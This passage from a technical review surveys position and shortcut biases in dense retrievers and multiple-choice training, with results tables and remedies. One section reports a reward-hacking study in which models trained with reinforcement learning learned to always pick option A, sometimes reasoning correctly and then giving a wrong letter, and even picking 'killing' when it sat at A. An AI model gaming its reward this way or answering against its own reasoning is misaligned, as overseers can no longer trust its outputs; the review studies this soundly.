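
where s is the list of scores for the different positions. It is 0 if all the scores are equal. On SQuAD-PosQ, text-embedding-3-large scores between 0.711 and 0.852, so its PSI is 1 − 0.711/0.852, or about 0.17. A retriever that is equally bad everywhere also has a PSI of 0, so the index means little without the average score. Chance variation also raises it, especially when there are many small groups of questions.

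*PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten dense retrievers in ten languages, using the index to compare positions only among documents of similar length. This separated the effect of position from that of length. The average PSI was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for the longest documents, those of 1,536 to 2,048 tokens. The PSI of NV-Embed-v2, which had seemed robust, rose from 0.19 to 0.81, and the model favoured the end of English documents. It had been trained mostly on short English texts. The most stable retriever on the longest documents was inf-retriever-v1, with a PSI of 0.18.

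### Building training sets that differ only in position

These studies compare existing retrievers, which differ in many ways besides their training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained the same models on evidence from different parts of documents. They describe earlier work as observational, but Hofstätter and colleagues had already run an experiment with swapped training passages. That experiment only removed a skew towards the start, whereas the new one also tested whether training could create a preference for the middle or the end.

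The researchers took English Wikipedia articles of 256 to 8,192 characters and divided each into three equal parts. For each part, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a query that only that part should answer. It used the same imagined user, difficulty level and approximate length for all three queries to keep their style similar.

Three rerankers then checked each query q against the parts separately. A query stayed only if every reranker R gave the intended part a clearly higher score than either of the others:

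R(q, intended part) − max R(q, other part) ≥ 0.3.

Requiring this margin kept 481,236 of about 2.9 million queries. Another language model judged that, for 90.4% of the queries with this margin, the intended part contained the answer and the other two did not. The same was true of 51.4% of the queries for which the intended part did not rank first.

| Part of the article | Queries kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
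| Beginning | 335,650 | 69.7% |
| Middle | 62,904 | 13.1% |
| End | 82,682 | 17.2% |

About 70% of the queries that passed the filter concerned the beginning of an article, although the generator had targeted the beginning, middle and end. If it wrote equal numbers of queries for each part, about 34% of those for the beginning passed, compared with 6% for the middle and 8% for the end. The skew grew as the filter became stricter. When the intended part only had to rank first, 46% of the remaining queries concerned the beginning. Queries about the beginning probably passed more often because an article's opening names its subject, while later parts may use only "she" or "the company" and look less relevant when read alone.

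The filter improved the queries' quality, but a retriever trained on them without resampling would still learn a strong skew towards the beginning of documents. Yu, Han and Park avoided this by sampling equal numbers from five ranges of document length. The smallest group, queries about the middle of the longest articles, had 8,189 examples, so each single-position set had 5 × 8,189 = 40,945. The balanced set had 2,729 examples for each of the 15 combinations of position and length, or 40,935 in total.

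They trained eight models on each of the four sets, for 32 runs in total. The models had between 110 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Four were encoders, in which every token can use the whole text, and four were decoders, in which a token can use only itself and the tokens before it. For each model, only the training data changed between runs. Each batch contained documents of similar length, so that a model could not use length to identify the relevant one.

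### The preference followed the training data

All eight models retrieved best when the answer was near the position used in training. When SQuAD-PosQ answers were in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B had an nDCG@10 of 0.672 after start-only training and 0.415 after end-only training. When answers started after 500 characters, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702. The next table shows each model's PSI on SQuAD-PosQ.

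| Model | Start only | Middle only | End only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
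| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Balanced training gave the lowest PSI for every model. Across SQuAD-PosQ, FineWeb-PosQ and four subject areas of PosIR, PSI was 56 to 87% lower than after training on the worst of the three skewed sets. The reduction was sometimes much smaller when compared with start-only training, which is closer to the skew in real data. For Qwen3-0.6B on PosIR, PSI was 0.341 with start-only training and 0.261 with balanced training.

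Balancing the training set lowered average accuracy on SQuAD-PosQ only slightly, if at all. The balanced set gave the best mean nDCG@10 for five of the eight models and was at most 0.007 behind the best skewed set for the other three. Redrawing the training sets three times for ModernBERT-base and Qwen3-0.6B produced the same pattern each time.

The parts of an article differ in content as well as position, so a start-trained retriever might have learned to look for definitions and other introductory material. To test this, Yu, Han and Park took documents they had not used in training and moved the third containing the evidence to the beginning, middle or end, without changing the query or the text of the other two thirds. For ModernBERT-base models trained on one position, the evidence's new location accounted for 83 to 92% of the variation in average scores, and moving it changed nDCG@10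 by up to 0.377. With balanced training, the change was less than 0.01. Content still mattered in some cases, accounting for 28% of the variation in start-trained Qwen3-0.6B.

The preference also appeared on 66,639 questions that people had written in Korean, although the position-controlled training was entirely in English. Start-trained Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.639 on the earliest answers and 0.300 on the latest, while the end-trained version scored 0.351 and 0.604. These results are evidence against another possible explanation, that GPT-4o-mini phrased queries about the beginning differently.

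The experiment tested only evidence that was all in one third of the document or evenly spread, so it does not show how strong the bias would be with the 70% share that the filter produced. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments on readers, the first-sentence shortcut faded once enough training answers were outside the first sentence. It is unknown whether retrievers have a similar threshold.

### What architecture explains

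Position bias also has architectural explanations. Yu, Han and Park cite a proof that letting each token attend only to earlier text, as decoders do, favours early tokens, and that adding layers strengthens the effect. Another study they cite links the bias in encoders to the token whose vector represents the document, because that token attends mostly to early text. RoPE, a common way of encoding position, instead favours nearby tokens. This should give more weight to the end of a document when the model takes the document's vector from its last token.

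None of these explanations fits all the evidence. Encoders favour the beginning even though they can attend to later text. Qwen3-Embedding also favours the beginning, although it uses RoPE and takes its document vector from the last token. In PosIR, Zeng and colleagues found no clear relationship between position bias and a model's size, type of attention or way of forming the document vector. In the controlled experiment, the same architecture could favour the beginning, middle or end depending on its training set. ModernBERT-base favoured the part of the document where the training evidence appeared, with each of four ways of forming the vector.

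A model needs some information about position to learn such a preference. When Yu, Han and Park removed BERT's position information and retrained it, the preference for the trained position disappeared, though the model could still retrieve documents. TinyLlama-NoPE has no explicit position information but still developed the preference. Because it is a decoder, it can infer a token's position from how much text comes before it.

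The models had only weak position biases before this training. The researchers compared the vector of a whole document with the vectors of its ten equal parts. In ModernBERT-base, the highest and lowest similarities differed by 0.032 before training and by 0.259 after start-only training. Three of the decoders had almost no bias except for a high similarity to the last part, probably because their document vector comes from the last token. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the final third of a document changed its vector far more than removing either of the other thirds. Start-only training reversed this pattern, and end-only training strengthened it.

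Some of the models' initial tendencies survived training. When the researchers moved evidence through MS MARCO documents, similarity to the query peaked where expected from the training data in five of the eight models. In the other three, it peaked at the very end for GPT-2-medium even after start-only training, just past the middle for BERT-base after end-only training, and at the start for TinyLlama-NoPE after middle-only training. These differences in similarity were often small, and on SQuAD-PosQ all three models still ranked documents as expected from their training position.

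The experiment shows that training data can set the direction of the bias, but not that every existing retriever acquired its bias this way. The models were small, the queries were synthetic, and the training left out hard negatives, the deliberately similar but irrelevant documents that many retrievers learn from. Data preparation may also contribute. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) mentions truncation, in which developers cut long texts to a maximum length, so the later parts never appear in training.

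### When an early preference helps

A preference for early text can help when the test has the same skew. Yu, Han and Park tested their models on three datasets from BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests. In FEVER and HotpotQA, most of the evidence is near the beginning of the document, while in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, it is more spread out. The table shows nDCG@10 averaged over the eight models.

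| Dataset | Start only | Middle only | End only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.491 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.165 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.393 |

Balanced training therefore has a real disadvantage if users' questions mostly concern the openings of documents, but it doesn't fail badly when the evidence comes later.

These failures also affect the final answers. The researchers had a larger language model, Qwen3-8B, answer about 12,000 SQuAD questions using the top passage from each of the four Qwen3-0.6B retrievers. With the start-trained retriever, F1 was 52.3 for the earliest answers and 28.9 for the latest. With the balanced retriever, the scores were 47.5 and 45.4. Its average F1 was 48.6, against 46.0 for the best skewed retriever. When the retriever missed the right passage, F1 was between 12.0 and 14.4, lower than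 when the model answered the same questions without any passage.

### Evidence position and answer frequency

The position of the evidence is separate from how often each answer is correct. Every answer in a dataset could be equally common even if all the evidence were in the first third of the documents. In practice, the two can change together. The opening of a biography often gives a date and place of birth, so a start-only training set may contain more dates and places than an end-only one. Dua and colleagues balanced entity types for BioASQ, but Yu, Han and Park did not balance them in their work, so their test with rearranged documents is important for separating the effects of evidence position and answer frequency.

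The usual check for partial-input clues would not reveal a retriever's bias towards early text. The retriever still needs the query to choose between documents, since every document has an opening, and it may do very well on a test where the evidence comes early. Exposing the bias requires moving the evidence or grouping the questions by where their evidence occurs.

The correction for outdated answer frequencies doesn't help either, because rescaling a document's score can't recover information that its vector barely represents. An alternative to retraining is to divide each document into short passages and score them separately, an older approach that Coelho and colleagues describe. PosIR's results suggest this would reduce the bias, which was weakest in short documents, but the system would have to store and search many more vectors.

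## Multiple-choice training in which one option letter is usually correct

A model trained on passages with the answer in the first sentence still has to find the right words within that sentence. But in multiple-choice training where the correct option always has the same letter, a model can answer every question correctly without reading anything. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar built such a training set for *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used it for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely.

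### Maths problems with the correct answer always at A

The questions come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. For each problem, GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong options meant to look like the results of common mistakes. The training set had 1,266 questions. In one version of it, the correct answer was always option A. The control version had the same questions with the options shuffled. The test set had 135 new questions with the correct option in random positions.

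The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using up to three random seeds for each. In the first stage of training, the models gave only a letter. In the second, they gave a letter followed by reasoning, and in the third, reasoning followed by a letter. The researchers rewarded the right format and the right letter, but not good reasoning.

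All 1,266 questions in the always-A set are labelled correctly, but a model that always picks A earns the same reward on them as a model that works out every answer. The reward therefore does not favour working out the answers, and checking the labels or the training accuracy would not show which of the two a model had learned to do.

The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strongly such a group pushes a model towards one of two verdicts. Applied to the choice between A and any other letter, their formula gives an expected push towards A of

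(n − 1) h (1 − h) (μ_A − μ_other),

where n is the number of answers in the group, h is the probability that the model chooses A, and the two μ's are the average rewards for choosing A and for choosing another letter.

A model that guesses has an h of 0.25. With groups of eight, every question in the always-A set pushes the model towards A by 7 × 0.1875 × 1, or about 1.31, because A scores 1 and the other letters score 0. In the shuffled set, only a quarter of the questions do this. On the rest, A scores 0 and the other letters score 1/3 on average, which pushes the model away from A by about 0.44. The two effects cancel exactly, because three times as many questions push away from A with a third of the strength. The model can then improve only by telling the options apart.

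### Which models learned to choose A

After shuffled training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% of the test questions correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After always-A training, it answered 26% correctly and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and chose A only slightly too often.

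The formula suggests one reason for this resistance. If a model already solves a problem on every attempt, all its answers earn the same reward, so training on that problem doesn't change the model. A model that can do most of the maths therefore has fewer opportunities to learn the shortcut. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1-8B was capable of 82% and still collapsed. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible.

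The first training stage may also have contributed. Models had to name a letter without writing out steps, and few models of this size can do multi-step arithmetic that way. Choosing A would have been by far the easiest way to earn the reward, and the habit could have persisted after they were allowed to reason. All the models went through this stage, so the experiment does not show how much it mattered.

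### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong letter

Some models that chose A could still do the maths. One test question gives the prices of three juice boxes and asks how much more the third costs than the second. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out prices of $11 and $9 and a difference of $2, which was option D. It then answered A, which was $3.

The researchers counted such cases in two ways, both of which require the chosen option to be wrong. A numeric check compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer. In the other method, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the reasoning supports the correct solution. The table shows these cases as a percentage of all test answers. The last two columns are for models trained for 200 more steps on the shuffled set after always-A training.

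| Model | Shuffled, numeric | Shuffled, judge | Always A, numeric | Always A, judge | Retrained, numeric | Retrained, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 11.4 | 28.6 | 42.7 | 17.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 5.7 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.2 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 14.3 |
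| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 29.1 | 1.2 | 11.1 |

The two methods disagree most for Qwen2.5-3B after always-A training, at 19% and 66%. A model that always chose A would get about 75% of a balanced test wrong. For such a model, nearly all errors would have followed correct reasoning if the 66% figure were right, but only about a quarter if the 19% figure were.

The numeric check is probably too strict, since it can miss correct reasoning that stops before the final subtraction or ends by mentioning another number. The judge may be too lenient, since even after shuffled training it found correct reasoning with a wrong letter in 22% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers, compared with 1.5% for the numeric check. But both rates rose sharply in the models that learned the shortcut, so the effect appears with either method.

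Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar when they trained a model on logic puzzles and rewarded it for claiming, without proof, that a conclusion followed from the given facts. The model came to make this claim even when it was false. But a simple classifier that they had fitted to the model's internal vectors before this training could still identify the true answer.

Rewarding only the answer letter also allows other shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports that models in medical multiple-choice training reveal the answer before reasoning about it, or put their reasoning outside the required section.

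### Other subjects and retraining

Mishra and colleagues tested whether the preference for A extended beyond maths, using 50 exam questions from the MMLU collection, ten each from biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72 to 80% of them after always-A training, compared with 24 to 32% after shuffled training. In one run of Qwen2.5-3B, the share rose from 34% to 82%.

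The researchers also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people (A) and earning it through honest work (B). Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples after always-A training and in 4% after shuffled training. When the researchers swapped the two options, the always-A model's share fell to 0%, so it had learned to prefer the letter, not the content. Qwen2.5-3B chose killing in 26% of samples when it was option A, and most of the larger models almost never did.

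Retraining on the shuffled set worked well for some models and poorly for others. Qwen2.5-3B almost stopped choosing wrong letters after correct reasoning, while Qwen2.5-1.5B still did so often, with large differences between runs. On the MMLU questions, two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time, slightly more often than any run did before retraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B also still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A.

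GRPO may explain why the habit can be hard to undo. If a model chooses A with a probability of 0.99, a group of eight answers will be all As 92% of the time. All eight then get the same reward for correctness, even if A is wrong, so the model gets no signal to try another letter.

With 135 test questions, an accuracy of 67% has a standard error of about four points, so chance can't explain a drop to 26%. The evidence from other subjects is weaker. A share of 25% on 50 questions has a standard error of about six points, which is small compared with a 50-point rise but too large for close comparisons between models. Only one prompt tests the choice between killing and honest work, and repeating it 50 times does not show how the model would respond to other prompts.

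### When three quarters of the answers are C

Correct answers are unlikely to all be A in a real dataset. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker skew by rearranging MMLU's training questions so that about 75% of the correct options were C. They left the test answers evenly distributed. They trained Llama 3 8B with COCONUT, which replaces written reasoning steps with internal vectors that people can't read. The training was supervised, using correct answers and no reward.

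Accuracy on the test questions was only slightly lower than after training on the original data, but the share of the model's wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%. A model with no letter preference would choose C in about 25% of its errors. At an accuracy of 60%, for example, wrong C answers would rise from 12% to 28% of all answers.

This change may not show up in accuracy on a balanced test. When a model has no evidence about which option is right, it has a 25% chance of being correct whether it always guesses C or picks at random. When it has some evidence, it chooses B over C only if the evidence for B is more than nine times as strong, because C was correct about nine times as often in training. A model that is confident about most questions it can answer would therefore rarely switch its answer to C.

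The skewed data also had many counterexamples, whereas the always-A set had none. A second experiment by the same researchers is consistent with this difference mattering. They added to each HotpotQA training question a passage related to the correct answer that did not state it. The trained model's accuracy was near 100% when the test passages were related to the correct answer, 13% without added passages, and close to zero when they were related to a wrong answer.

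Zhang, Tang and colleagues attribute the C preference to COCONUT, but they did not train a comparison model on the same skewed data using written reasoning. A 75% skew might have produced the same preference with any training method. They also used only one model in these experiments, so it is unclear how strong a skew would produce the preference in other models.

### Where language models put the correct option

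Training sets can become skewed by accident if a language model writes the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option questions on five school subjects, about 1,000 per model. None of the models distributed the correct answers evenly across the four positions. The table shows how often some models put the correct option first, with and without letters on the options.

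| Model | Correct option first, with letters | Correct option first, without letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |

When the options were labelled with letters, the Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to put the correct answer at B, the Gemini models tended to put it at B or C, and nearly all the models used D too rarely. The skew also varied by subject. Llama-3.2-3B's distribution was fairly even in biology but extremely uneven in history, and most models tended to put the correct answer to maths questions at A. A dataset that mixes subjects could therefore be balanced overall and still let a model predict the correct letter from the subject.

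The models seem to select the correct answer's position before they write the options. A small classifier could predict the position better than chance from a model's internal vectors at the end of the question. Adding a suitable vector at that point moved up to 22% of Llama-3.2-3B's correct answers from A to B, compared with 8 to 10% for random vectors of the same size. However, adding the vector sometimes changed the question itself, turning one about the world's largest desert into one about the largest continent.

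Asking for a balanced distribution made the positions more even, especially in the larger models and those trained to reason. Shuffling the options afterwards is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Tang and colleagues did not train any models on the questions, so the effect of these skews is unknown. In the table with letters, the largest share for the first position is 48%, well below the 75% used for C.

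The reward can be skewed as well as the data. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into a choice between two responses, A and B, and rewards the model for choosing the better one. If the better response usually came first, the model could learn to answer A. Other systems use a reward model, which is trained to score answers and can score an option higher because of its position. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much the accuracy of five reward models depended on the position of the correct option. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 percentage points. Removing the internal directions that represented position reduced the largest value to 4.3 but barely changed some of the others.

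### Letter preferences and contaminated tests

Later studies found letter preferences like those Zheng, Zhou and colleagues measured in 2023. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions about scientific papers chose D for 22 of 50 questions, although the correct letters were probably close to evenly distributed. *SCOPE* (2025) found that several GPT, Llama and Gemini models most often chose the first option, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D.

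Ordinary training can reduce a model's preference for particular option letters. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, which had favoured C, and Llama 3, which had favoured C and D, on up to 1,514 questions from the US bar exam. As the number of training questions grew, both preferences shrank and accuracy rose. Their measure of preference compares how often a model chooses each letter with how often that letter is correct, so a model that matched those frequencies would score zero, meaning no preference, even if it answered every question wrong. The rise in accuracy makes that unlikely here, although part of the rise came from models learning to give their answers in a readable format.

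Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, present evidence that option position is only a minor reason for high scores on multiple-choice tests. They gave 17 models the options from six datasets without the questions. Many models still scored well above chance. One reached 74.9% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning where random guessing would score 25%. Shuffling the options made almost no difference to the scores. For example, the average on the science questions of ARC-Challenge changed from 38.37% to 38.19%.

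Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions had a larger effect, lowering Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%. The researchers therefore suspected contamination: the models had seen the test questions in training and remembered which options belonged together. To test this, they trained models on the questions from 15 subjects and compared those subjects with 15 others from the same dataset. The table shows accuracy when the models were not shown the questions.

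| Model and dataset | Trained subjects, before | Trained subjects, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 30.8% | 63.1% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU (Chinese) | 33.3% | 62.9% | 32.0% | 34.4% |

Contamination can clearly help a model score high without seeing the question. But the rise of almost nine points on the other MMLU subjects suggests that Llama 2 also learned something more general, such as what correct options tend to look like. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 17 models' original scores came from contamination, because the researchers couldn't inspect those models' training data. They left out chat models, which may refuse to answer when there is no question.

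These results are compatible with the always-A study. Cao and colleagues ask why existing models do well on existing tests, where the correct letters are roughly balanced. A model that always chose A would score about 25% on such a test, both before and after shuffling. The shuffling test can therefore show that a letter preference isn't raising the scores, but it can't rule out the preference itself. Mishra and colleagues instead controlled which letters were correct in training and measured what the models learned from them. A skew in the training letters can have a large effect on what models learn even if it explains little about published scores.

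### Shuffling, repeated questions and corrected probabilities

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the options before training. With 1,266 questions and four letters, each letter would be correct about 317 times, with a standard deviation of about 15. Reshuffling in every pass through the data also prevents the model from memorising a letter for each question. Shuffling needs some care when an option is "both A and B" or an explanation refers to a letter. It removes only clues tied to position. The video models that Shin and colleagues trained learned a text shortcut even though the correct answers in their training questions were spread nearly evenly across the letters.

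In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present each training question in five orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA. They compare each answer's reward with the average over all five orders, and add a reward for answers whose content matches the most common choice across them. A model that always chose A would pick different content in most of the orders and lose both kinds of reward. They report less selection bias than earlier methods on seven tests, while largely maintaining accuracy.

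The five orders are unbalanced. The first four put each option in every position once, but the reversed order puts the original A at D a second time. If this method started from the always-A set, D would be correct in 40% of the training prompts. The reward for consistency would discourage a model from exploiting this imbalance, and using only the first four orders would remove it.

Once a model is trained, one can ask it each question several times with the options in different orders and combine the answers. *PageRecall* used three orders and a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2% on its development questions, though only two answers changed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probabilities over up to 24 orders, which improved accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Processing the question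 only once for all the orders reduced computation, measured in tokens, by about 36 to 55%.

They also fine-tuned the models, without using correct answers, to give each option the same probability in every order. A model could do this by giving all the options equal probability, so they added a penalty for uncertainty. Fine-tuning reduced the variation between orders by 58% on average, and the models then needed only one pass per question. Like voting, this makes answers more consistent but does not ensure that they are right.

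Zheng, Zhou and colleagues proposed another remedy, PriDe, in their earlier study. It estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of content, then divides each letter's probability by that estimate, much like the correction for outdated answer frequencies. In Guda and colleagues' tests, PriDe improved accuracy more than fine-tuning did but nearly tripled the variation between option orders.

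Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, explain how a remedy can improve one measure of bias and not another. They ask each question in every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once at each letter. A common bias score is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. They prove that, under these conditions,

bias score = flip rate × positional skew.

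The flip rate is the share of questions for which the model's chosen content changes between rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers to those questions. The other questions don't affect the score, because a model that chooses the same content in every rotation chooses each letter exactly once.

Suppose one model changes its choice on 40% of questions, and 40% of its answers to those questions are A, with 20% for each other letter. Its skew is 0.087 and its score is 0.035. A second model changes its choice on only 10% of questions, but 85% of its answers to those questions are A, with 5% for each other letter, which gives a skew of 0.346 and the same score of 0.035. The score therefore doesn't distinguish frequent changes with a slight bias towards A from rare changes with a strong bias. A model that always chose A would have a flip rate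 of 1 and the highest possible score, 0.433.

The researchers compared remedies on 41 models and 12 datasets. For the reversal method, they asked each question with its options in the given order and in reverse, then multiplied each option's two probabilities. In the table, the accuracy gap is the difference between accuracy when the correct option has the most favorable letter and accuracy when it has the least favorable. Ranking changes are the share of model pairs whose order depends on how the options are rotated. The last column is the change in the share of questions on which a model chooses the same wrong option every time.

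| Remedy | Accuracy gap, points | Ranking changes | Change in accuracy, points | Change in consistent errors, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe mainly lowers the positional skew, and reversal mainly lowers the flip rate. Both roughly halve the accuracy gap, but only reversal makes model rankings more stable. Reversal also makes more answers consistently wrong than it makes right, so Ok and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside the positional skew and flip rate.

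Reversal would probably do little for a model trained on the always-A set. It swaps A with D and B with C, which cancels a preference that falls steadily from A to D. But a strong preference for A alone boosts the first option in one order and the last in the other, leaving both ahead of the middle two. PriDe could remove that preference only if the letter probabilities still contained some information about the right answer. Nobody has tested either remedy on these models. For the models that still reason correctly, reading the answer from the reasoning instead of the letter might recover more correct answers.

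## Whether tests on other datasets reveal reliance on shortcuts

Shuffling the options exposes a letter preference because it changes which letter is correct. Researchers often check for shortcuts more generally by testing the model on a dataset from another source. For example, they might train a model on SQuAD, test it on NewsQA and TriviaQA, and take good scores as a sign that the model has not learned a shortcut. This reasoning works only if the shortcut fails more often in the new dataset than in the old one.

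### When both datasets have the same skew

Suppose model A gets 90% of questions right when a shortcut leads to the correct answer and 70% when it doesn't, while model B gets 84% right in both cases. Which model scores higher overall depends on the share of questions the shortcut fits.

| Share of questions that the shortcut fits | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the training source | 86% | 84% |
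| 80%, in another dataset with the same skew | 86% | 84% |
| 50% | 80% | 84% |
| 20% | 74% | 84% |

If the second dataset has the same skew as the first, testing on it will confirm the wrong ranking of models. A shared skew is plausible because people often build datasets in similar ways, for instance by writing questions while looking at the passage.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many standard robustness tests have this flaw. On most of them, models that score higher on the training source also score higher on the new data. The researchers contend that a test able to detect harmful shortcuts should not show such a strong correlation. In the example, the two rankings agree at 80% and disagree at 50%. But the correlation doesn't prove that the models use shortcuts, since a model that reads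 better also tends to score higher everywhere.

### Splitting the test data by whether the shortcut works

A more direct method is to divide one test set into questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik et al., 2024) does this for seven suspected shortcuts in SQuAD. For each shortcut, it uses a program to assign every question a number, such as the length of its answer in words, and then splits the questions at a threshold.

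They then drew 800 questions from each group 100 times and computed the model's exact match on each draw. Let L and U be the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a group's scores. The measure, which they call prediction bias, is

prediction bias = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁).

Prediction bias is the low end of the better group's score range minus the high end of the worse group's. On samples of 800 questions, model A would mostly score between 87.9% and 92.1% where the shortcut works, and between 66.8% and 73.2% where it fails. The observed gap is 20 points, and the prediction bias is 87.9 − 73.2 = 14.7 points.

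This estimate is cautious and misses small effects. A gap between 90% and 86% would count as zero, and a larger test set would not help, because the samples always have 800 questions. The choice of thresholds, by contrast, probably inflates the figures for BERT-base somewhat, because Mikula and colleagues picked those that gave that model the largest bias on the same test questions.

A gap can also arise because one group of questions is harder for everyone. To estimate this, the researchers applied the measure to SQuAD's human annotators, scoring them against each other. The table shows prediction bias in points on SQuAD for all models, including the one trained on TriviaQA.

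| Feature used to split the questions | BERT-base, trained on SQuAD | RoBERTa-large, trained on SQuAD | RoBERTa-large, trained on TriviaQA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 12.5 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 13.6 |
| Distance from the answer to the question's words | 8.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Similarity of question and answer, weighted towards rare words | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Number of names of the type the question asks for | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
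| Words shared by question and passage | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Answer's place relative to the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Sentence that contains the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Answer length produces the largest gap, but the gap is just as large for people, who probably disagree more often about where a long answer should stop. The answer's distance from the question's words is much better evidence of a shortcut, because BERT-base has a bias of 8.6 points and people have almost none.

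The zeros for the answer's sentence fit Ko and colleagues' results for BERT trained on all of SQuAD. These zeros don't mean that the models can't learn the shortcut, since BERT learned it when every training answer was in the first sentence.

Training on TriviaQA increased almost every bias. The model matched only 21.3% of the longer SQuAD answers exactly, probably because it had learned to give short ones. RoBERTa-large models trained on Natural Questions and AdversarialQA had average biases of 2.5 and 2.3 points, close to the SQuAD model's 2.8, even though people wrote AdversarialQA's questions to fool existing models. The Natural Questions model had a bias of 5.4 points for names of the right type, larger than the SQuAD model's, so training on data from a different source does not guarantee that a model learns different shortcuts.

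### Lower bias without better scores elsewhere

Mikula and colleagues then tried three remedies on BERT-base against every shortcut in the table except the last. Resampling repeats training examples from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. The learned mixin, from Clark and colleagues, trains the model alongside a bias model. Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less certain about examples that are easy for a bias model. Each remedy's row shows the average over six models, one for each shortcut.

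| Remedy | Prediction bias for the targeted shortcut | Exact match in the harder group | Change in F1 on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 75.1 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.45 |
| Learned mixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.33 |

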